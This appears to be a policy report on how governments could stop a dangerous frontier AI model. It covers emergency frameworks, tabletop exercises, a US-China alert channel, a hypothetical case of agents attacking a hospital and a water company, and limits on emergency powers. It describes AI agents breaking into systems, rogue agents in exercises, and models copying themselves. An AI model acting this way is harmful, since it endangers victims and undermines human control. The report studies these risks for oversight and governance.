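China already has a general emergency system into which it is fitting AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases, and authorities have used them for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. In February 2025 a new national plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest what each phase could involve for AI:

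- **Prevention and preparedness:** developers decide in advance which dangerous capabilities to test for and what they will do if a model has them.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** developers test models repeatedly and watch for suspicious requests, while companies that rent out computing power look for models copying themselves.
- **Response and rescue:** developers suspend or restrict access to the model, including inside the company, and report the incident.
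- **Recovery and reconstruction:** developers investigate without looking for someone to blame, then change their rules and rehearse again.

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines in September 2025 that apply the same phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The severity levels let officials attach a different response to each one in advance.

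The system has gaps when applied to a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published their risk evaluation results. The guidelines are also advice to providers, so they don't establish who could force an unwilling developer to stop.

An episode in early 2026 suggests how Chinese authorities might act. An open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments, and officials warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, which was sensible because the software was already on other people's computers.

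### What governments have rehearsed

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents on June 13, 2024. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), it lasted four hours and had more than 50 experts respond to a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the exercises' goals, which were mostly about sharing information, but doesn't include any findings. The AI Kill Switch Act would have CISA's head carry out shutdown orders, which would need a different kind of practice.

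RAND has run exercises that more closely resemble a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss the options and recommend a response to the president. By October 2025, the wider series included 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, according to Girven.

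The European version has the more informative design. In three sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, the organisers introduced an equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards, which removed the leverage the officials had been relying on. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* lists six issues that dominated the discussions. The first is when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. Somani and colleagues had found the same threshold missing from companies' safety frameworks.

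Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI scenarios in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately. The G7's finance ministers also plan exercises on AI risks but had not set a date by mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

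That month, Britain was still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies government is designed to handle. It was also considering how companies should identify and report near misses.

A short exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it is a poor test of whether a court would uphold an order or whether a company could find every running copy of its model.

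### The US-China channel for AI incidents

An AI agent's break-in at a foreign bank or power company may look like an attack by a hostile state. A quick message from the government of the country the agent came from could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, if the recipient believed it.

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents", but SI ("super intelligence") is just President Trump's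 preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent described the channel on November 10 as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is therefore hard to tell whether the two countries have set up the channel or only agreed to build it.

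Earlier channels give some reason for doubt. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. An AI incident would be even harder to handle, because the two governments share no definitions or procedures for one. Technical staff who exchange routine test messages every week might find it easier to keep talking during a political dispute, though China has cancelled working-level military talks in protest before.

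### An invented case: the developer refuses to pause

This fictional case uses the law in force in early December 2026. An American company hosts a frontier model on its own servers in the United States and sells API access to customers in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The model was released in 2026 and counts as a systemic-risk model under the EU AI Act. While working on customers' ordinary tasks, agents running on the model start breaking into the systems of an American software firm, a Belgian hospital group and a British water company.

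At 9 a.m. on a Monday in Washington (hour 0), the victims trace the attacks to the developer's servers and alert the company and their governments. The developer suspects that someone has forged the traces and refuses to pause the model.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | No federal authority; California within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The AI Office, without undue delay | Nobody, by the developer; the water company may have to tell its regulator |
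| Who may order what | Commerce can require a licence for foreign users; a judge can order a full halt | The Commission can keep the model off the market; data protection authorities can limit its use of personal data | A judge can grant an injunction; the data protection regulator can issue an urgent notice |
| Earliest lawful stop | Same day for foreign users; for everyone, once a judge agrees | Same day, but only for customers in the EU | Once a judge agrees |
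| Earliest review | Two days after a court order made without notice, or sooner if the judge allows; no set date for an export letter | As soon as the developer asks the EU court for an urgent suspension | As soon as a judge can hear the developer |
| Main legal doubt | Whether using an API is an export; whether the developer is liable for acts it did not intend | Whether the Commission could lawfully give itself this power | Whether an order could be enforced against servers abroad |

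The next table separates what is assumed in this case from what the law fixes.

| Time | Assumed | Fixed by law |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The victims present their evidence and the developer refuses to pause | California's reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident |
| Hour 6 | Commerce sends an export letter; the developer blocks foreign internet addresses but keeps serving Americans | The licence requirement applies at once, without a hearing |
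| Hour 24 | An American judge orders the developer to stop the model, without waiting to hear its side; the European Commission orders it off the EU market | The judge's order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the developer agrees to more |
| Hour 72 | The judge hears the developer and keeps the order in place | The developer can seek this hearing on two days' notice |
| Day 15 | The judge has to decide whether to grant a longer injunction | The temporary order runs out; California's report is due if the developer discovered the incident at hour 0 |

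The developer's doubts could delay the reports. It could argue that California's deadlines have not begun because it has discovered only an accusation. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but the developer could dispute whether the hospital's problems qualify. New York's 72-hour deadline doesn't apply until January 1, 2027. None of this delays a stop order in this case, because the victims have already told the governments.

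The export letter is the fastest order available, but it doesn't end the attack. Agents that American customers started are still running and can reach the Belgian hospital as easily as before. Filtering by location also exposes the developer to the legal risk that Anthropic avoided in June by switching off its models for everybody. A developer that was sure the letter was unlawful might gamble on winning in court.

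The European Commission's order has a similar limit. It would stop European customers from using the model, which would help if their tasks are setting off the attacks, but the agents on American servers could continue. A single day is also very optimistic for an interim measure. Officials would need a draft decision already on file and a prima facie breach, perhaps of the duty to secure the model. In competition law, the Commission took months to issue its order against Broadcom. A data protection authority might act sooner if the agents had copied patient records, but its order would probably apply only in its own country.

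In Britain, ministers cannot order the developer to do anything, because the powers they are seeking are not yet law. The data protection regulator can issue an urgent notice, but must give the company at least 24 hours to comply. The water company would probably do better to ask the High Court for an injunction. If the developer has a London office, the court can hold someone there responsible, though the engineers who can stop the model are in America.

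That leaves the American court order as the first measure that would stop the model for everyone. US computer-crime law lets victims sue for an injunction as well as damages. The software firm may struggle to get one, because the law generally requires intentional access and the developer never meant its model to attack anyone. The developer's position gets weaker once it has seen the evidence and kept the model running. Still, no court seems to have decided such a case, and a cautious judge might want to hear from the developer's engineers before issuing an order. If the developer disobeyed the order, it would be in contempt of court, a more immediate threat than a European fine.

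Obtaining an order that covers all users therefore causes the most delay. It takes 24 hours in this case, and several days would not be surprising. The July agents spread through Hugging Face within hours, so even 24 hours might be too slow for the first victims. They would have to defend themselves in the meantime by disconnecting systems and changing passwords.

The AI Kill Switch Act could shorten this step by letting Homeland Security order a full shutdown as soon as it determined that the model was pursuing an unintended goal, perhaps at hour 6. But the department would still need evidence by then, and a large developer might find it cheaper to pay the daily fine than to obey.

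By day 15 the judge's temporary order is about to expire, so the software firm needs better evidence to get a longer one. The export letter and the Commission's order have no end date. If the model turned out not to be the cause, the court order would probably be the easiest to undo.

The US-China channel would matter if the agents had also entered a Chinese bank. An American official who requested a call over the existing defence link at hour 0 would get through at hour 48, a day after the court had stopped the model. By then the Chinese government might already have blamed the US government.

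### The same case with an internal model

Now suppose that only the developer's own staff use the model, and the company still refuses to stop it. Most of the official powers would no longer apply. The European Commission generally can't restrict a model that has never been on the market, and an export letter would affect only foreign employees. The American victim can still sue, and the FBI can still seek a search warrant for the logs.

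The longest delay now comes before hour 0. No outsider has used the model, so the victims have no experience of how it behaves and may not know it exists. If identification took a week, as it did in July, and everything else went as before, the court order would come on day 8.

No existing law would shorten that week, and neither would a new stop power. A shared contact point might shorten it if victims could send it the addresses and login names an attacker had used, and every large developer had to check them against its records the same day. Wasil and colleagues' hotline could be the start of one. Companies that rent out computing power could also help, since they may notice a model running where it should not.

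### The same case with a cooperative developer

If the developer of the API model accepts the evidence, it can cut off its customers on Monday evening without being ordered to. It could first stop the agents involved in the attacks, then move hospitals and other essential customers to an earlier version. Governments would mainly have to check that it had done so. The reporting deadlines would also be clearer, because the developer could hardly deny that it had discovered the incident.

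Finding every running copy would probably take the longest. Cloud companies may host some, and the developer's own researchers may be using others. Nine days after learning of its probable role in the July attack, OpenAI found one more version of its research model still running. A customer-facing service should be easier to track than research work, but one forgotten copy could be enough to continue an attack.

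| Version of the case | Model fully stopped | Longest step | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold through an API, developer refuses | Hour 24 at best | Getting an order that covers all users | Assumption; the law sets no minimum or maximum |
| Internal only, developer refuses | About day 8 | Finding out whose model it is | The week it took in July |
| Sold through an API, developer cooperates | Monday evening for customers, possibly days for the last copy | Finding every copy | Anthropic's shutdown in June and OpenAI's search in July |

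The legal deadlines in all three versions concern reports, hearings and the expiry of orders. None requires an authority to decide by a particular hour, so how quickly the stop happens depends mostly on preparation. A government could measure some of that preparation now by asking each large developer, without warning, to list every running copy of one model and timing the answer.

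## How emergency powers are abused and what limits them

A government that has rehearsed can stop a dangerous model sooner, but it can also move faster against a company it dislikes. Officials abuse emergency powers in three main ways:

- pretext, where they use the power for some aim other than the danger they name
- stretching, where they read an old statute to cover something its drafters never had in mind
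- persistence, where they keep the measure going after the danger has passed

A single order can involve all three, but each needs a different remedy. A time limit does little about pretext, for example, because an official acting out of spite can do a lot of damage in a week.

### What cross-country studies have found

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. More surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Part of the reason may be that an extra requirement is one more rule to break. Governments in a hurry may also ignore demanding procedures. The count misses almost all declarations made on a pretext,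 because a government can follow every procedure and still have a hidden aim.

To test whether emergency powers save lives, two of the same researchers compared deaths in natural disasters across up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, controlling for the number of people affected, national income and the type of government. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more extra powers in an emergency, and the power to suspend basic rights seemed to account for most of the link. In larger disasters, governments with more of these powers also committed more physical abuses, such as torture.

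These results are a reason to doubt that more power leads to a better response, but they don't prove that the powers cost lives. The pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, which would be odd if using the powers did the harm. The constitutions may therefore partly reflect something else about these countries. The results also may not apply to AI incidents, because flood relief has little in common with switching off a model.

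### Emergencies that do not end

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to prevent permanent emergencies. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. Presidents routinely renew most of them. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that keeps a running list, counted around fifty in force in 2025. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 in response to the Iran hostage crisis.

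Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, some with good reason. But the sunset clause hardly works, because the president both holds the power and decides whether to renew it. If the president wants to keep an emergency, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

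Internet shutdowns are a closer comparison with AI, because a government orders a private company to switch off a service that many people use. The campaign group Access Now counted about 75 shutdowns in 2016, 283 in 39 countries in 2023, and 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Better monitoring probably explains some of the rise. Governments usually cite public safety or order, but many shutdowns coincide with protests or elections, and several governments have cut off internet access across whole regions to stop pupils cheating in exams.

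India's internet shutdowns show how officials can get around a time limit. In January 2020 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. Later that year the government capped each order at 15 days, but officials could issue a new order when the old one ran out. High-speed mobile internet did not return to all of Kashmir until February 2021, eighteen months after the government cut it off.

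An order can also remain a threat after it is lifted. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June export controls on Anthropic's models, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). He set no criteria for doing so. The controls lasted nineteen days, but Anthropic still has to run its business as though they could return at any time.

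### Tariffs under a sanctions law

The clearest recent case of a president stretching an emergency law involves the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the sanctions law that officials might have used against Fable 5. It lets the president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. No president had used it to impose tariffs until 2025, when President Trump taxed goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing drug trafficking and migration, and then goods from nearly every country, citing trade deficits.

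The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, and an appeals court agreed by 7 votes to 4 that August. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 that the act does not authorise tariffs. That ruling meant the majority did not need to decide whether the trade deficit was a real emergency. Trump announced replacement tariffs the same day under a trade law that limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

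The case is encouraging for anyone who wants courts to limit emergency powers, because the president lost on a policy he cared about a great deal. But the government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine months after the first ruling against them. Importers could at least ask for refunds, whereas an AI company that loses its customers for nine months can't recover them in the same way.

The ruling would also help a company challenge an export letter like the one Anthropic received. The company could argue that "export" does not cover a chatbot's answers, just as "regulate" does not cover a tax. However, the June order, unlike the tariffs, did not last long enough for the courts to reach a final decision.

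### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began with a July 2025 contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

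The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes what happened next. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and that no company working with the military could do business with Anthropic. For example, a caterer on an army base would have had to stop using Claude for its accounts.

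Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and refers more broadly to "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a separate court, so it was able to win one case and lose the other.

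#### The August finding of retaliation

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government gave its entire written justification in a four-page memo, complaining of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation.

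The government produced no evidence for that warning. The Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, and once the model is on the Pentagon's own systems, Anthropic cannot see it, change it or switch it off. Lin concluded that officials had made a basic mistake, which Anthropic could have corrected if they had told it their concerns beforehand. The officials had shown no urgency to justify skipping that step.

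Other evidence suggested that officials did not believe their own account. Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential. On March 4, the day after the designation, a Pentagon under secretary emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about draft contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here." From April, agencies were working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company.

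#### The contrary ruling in September

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its view of the risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Lin, apparently discussing the same episode, had noted that Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

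The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The judges relied on the timeline, as the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship until the contract talks failed.

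That reasoning is fairly convincing about the Pentagon's own purchases, since a customer may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes. It is less convincing about the wider campaign, because a contract dispute doesn't explain why a caterer should stop using Claude. The appeals court had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain, so its ruling leaves much of Lin's argument that the campaign was retaliatory intact.

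The appeals ruling also stretched the statute, according to Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or control its use. The majority held that someone can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Henderson replied that Congress meant people who act by deception. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different threat.

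CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling confuses open licensing terms with hostile acts. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably call any of them a supply-chain risk.

#### Where the dispute stands

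The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. The government made this point after losing in California, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

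The speed of review matters as much as the result. Anthropic filed its petition on March 9, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court agreed to expedite the case, but the decision still took 200 days. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. Most AI companies challenging an emergency order would be in the same position, because their losses are financial and the government's interest is national security.

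The 2018 act also normally requires an agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but the agency may delay both for an "urgent national security interest". In April the appeals court called the question of what counts as urgent novel and difficult, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute hardly seems urgent, since it had been running since the previous autumn and Hegseth wanted the military to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

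### Did the June export order belong to the same campaign?

Some people suspected that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic a second time. Rozenshtein raised the possibility three days after the order, noting that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities and that Hegseth had publicly celebrated. A court had already found one set of measures against Anthropic to be retaliation, so a court would examine the June order closely.

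There is also a good deal of evidence against the theory. A different department issued the order, after Amazon's researchers had found a real way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April. They lifted the controls within three weeks, which they had little reason to do if they wanted to ruin the company. A rival also had to accept limits, though softer ones. Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request.

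The public record does not prove the claim of a single campaign, which is probably too strong. It is easier to believe that officials who already distrusted Anthropic chose a harsher tool than they would have used on a company they liked. Hegseth's comments fit this explanation, but he did not run the department that sent the letter.

The Commerce Department could do a lot to settle whether it treated Anthropic unfairly by answering questions from Congress. In their June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard and whether it had sent, or planned to send, equivalent letters to other developers. An honest department would have records that answer these questions. If it had tested only Anthropic's models, the suspicion of unfair treatment would be much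 stronger.

### Can the law restrain an emergency power?

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the September 11 attacks, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to keep emergency powers from persisting. The executive could act alone for a week or two. Extending the emergency for about two months would then require a simple majority in the legislature. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and any further extension 80 percent. After about half a year, a small minority could therefore end the emergency by voting against an extension.

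This reverses the American arrangement, in which Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to stop an emergency that the president wants to continue. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which an emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs a 60 percent vote.

Under Ackerman's timetable, Congress would have had to vote on the June order by June 26. But legislators are poor judges of how serious a jailbreak is, and they might vote according to how they felt about the company. For AI, it would make more sense to raise the standard of proof over time and have a court apply it. Plausible evidence could be enough for the first three days, but after a month the government would have to show that the danger was more likely than not.

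Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule take nearly the opposite view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that in an emergency the executive has better information than judges or legislators and can act faster and more secretly. They say courts know this and defer, while statutes like the National Emergencies Act restrain almost nobody. They think deference is right as well as inevitable, because a judge who second-guesses officials is more likely to make things worse. In their view, the real restraints on a president are political, including elections, public opinion and the need for other people's trust.

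Some good evidence supports them. The National Emergencies Act has largely failed, and the appeals court deferred to the Pentagon much as they would predict. Politics also seems to have worked faster than law in June. Cybersecurity experts, customers and members of both parties objected to the controls, which ended before any judge had ruled.

But their argument for deferring to the executive depends on it knowing more than anyone else, and in an AI emergency the developer usually knows most. The Pentagon's memo rested on a mistake that an hour's conversation with Anthropic could have corrected. Deference makes less sense when officials have not consulted the people who built the system. Politics also offers weak protection to a company with few allies, and could encourage officials to target an unpopular one.

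### Necessity and proportionality

Human rights law also limits emergency powers. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a state may depart from some of its obligations in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is similar. Both treaties prohibit torture and slavery even in an emergency, and both require the state to notify an international body of what it has done.

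A dangerous chatbot would rarely threaten the life of a nation, so a government could seldom rely on these articles to stop one. It would not usually need to, because both treaties allow ordinary restrictions on freedom of expression if they are lawful, serve a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. In practice, the authority has to show that its order would help against the danger, that no milder measure would be enough, and that the harm to users is not excessive. The United States has joined the ICCPR, but its courts do not enforce it directly.

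The UN Human Rights Committee has said that a derogation must be limited in duration, geographical area and the matters it covers. Those are good limits for a stop order too. If a jailbreak affects only requests about hacking, an order to block those requests for a week would be much easier to justify than an order to stop the whole model indefinitely.

A British case on terrorism suggests how a court might apply these principles. After September 11, Britain derogated from the European Convention so that it could detain foreign terrorist suspects without trial. In 2004 most of the judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted the government's claim that there was an emergency. The court still ruled against the detentions, because British suspects could be just as dangerous and the government had left them free. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009.

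The June order restricted only foreign nationals, so it had the same flaw, though on a much less serious matter. The British judges did not need secret intelligence to notice the problem. A court that feels unable to judge whether a danger is real can still ask whether the order makes sense as a response to it.

### Scoring the main powers

In the table, each power scores 2 points for each safeguard it fully provides, 1 for partial protection and 0 for little or none. The scores reflect protections in the surrounding law as well as in the clause itself. Some scores are debatable.

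| Safeguard | US export letter | US supply-chain exclusion (§ 4713) | EU interim measures on AI models | GDPR Article 66 | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | UK amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Time limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent decision | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast review | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
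| Equal treatment of rivals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 14 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The export letter has the lowest score, and it is the only one of these powers that has taken a frontier model offline worldwide. Article 66 of the GDPR has the highest score, but it covers only the misuse of personal data. The EU's interim measures also score well, though the European Commission may have lacked the authority to create them.

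Five of the six powers have no fixed time limit. The two proposals set better criteria than existing American law because they define the incidents that would justify an order. But they would still leave the decision to a politician and would not require the government to treat comparable models alike. The EU powers get a point for equal treatment only because equality is a general principle of EU law, which a company would have to invoke in court.

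None of these laws would automatically compensate a customer whose business failed because of a mistaken order. EU courts can award damages for a sufficiently serious breach of the law, but such a breach is hard to prove. NC12's compensation provision does not cover an ordinary shutdown.

### Which safeguards would slow an order down?

Most limits on emergency powers would not slow the response to an AI incident. A government can publish its criteria years before an incident, a time limit takes one line in the order, and review happens after the model has stopped. Writing down the reasons might take an official an hour, but anyone about to cut off millions of people should already have them ready. If part of the evidence is secret, the official can give the company a summary.

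An independent decision takes time, though perhaps less than people assume. An on-call judge with some technical training could approve a stop order by telephone, as with a search warrant. In the most urgent cases, the official could act first and seek approval within 24 hours, as EU law allows police to do when they use facial recognition.

Hearing from the company first is harder to fit in, but it is valuable because the company can often point out a mistake. Lin accepted that a real risk can justify skipping the hearing, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money before the government freezes it. The AI equivalent would be a developer that might publish a model's weights as soon as it learned an order was coming. That justification doesn't apply to a company that hosts its own model and is answering the phone. In June, there was probably time to give the company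 an hour to respond.

A requirement to treat rival models equally could cause the most delay if officials had to test every rival before acting. They could instead stop the model they had evidence about and test the others within a week. If the rivals were just as dangerous, officials would have to extend the order to them or lift it.

Compensation takes no time during the crisis, but the prospect of paying it could make officials hesitate. A developer that earned $50 billion a year from one model would lose about $2.6 billion if an order suspended the model for nineteen days. A sensible law might require compensation only when a court later found that the order had no reasonable basis, and cap the amount. That would still discourage careless orders without making every honest mistake ruinously expensive.

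### When a government fails to use its power

Too many safeguards against abuse could lead officials to leave a power unused even when it could prevent a disaster. American regulators had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash, but they let it keep flying.

Officials have reasons to delay an emergency order. If they stop a model, the companies that lose access will complain the same day, and nobody may ever know whether the order prevented an attack. Officials who do nothing can usually say later that the evidence was unclear. Dividing the power among many people makes delay more likely. Ryoji Morii, a consultancy founder interviewed by TechRound, warns that authority that is "too diffuse" becomes useless when it is needed.

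Strict safeguards can also lead a government to use a different law. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broad emergency powers, but regulations under it lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. No government has used those powers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied mainly on an older public health law and a new act of Parliament. They said, correctly, that they had time to legislate, but the public health law also let them impose lockdowns with less immediate scrutiny.

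An American government could avoid a well-designed AI statute in the same way, by sending another export letter, so a new stop power would need to be as quick to use as the letter.

Some safeguards make officials more willing to act. For example, a short time limit makes it easier to sign an order on limited evidence. A law could also require officials to record their reasons when they decide not to act on a serious warning. At present, an official who orders a stop may have to defend it in court, while one who ignores a warning usually doesn't have to explain that decision unless something goes wrong.
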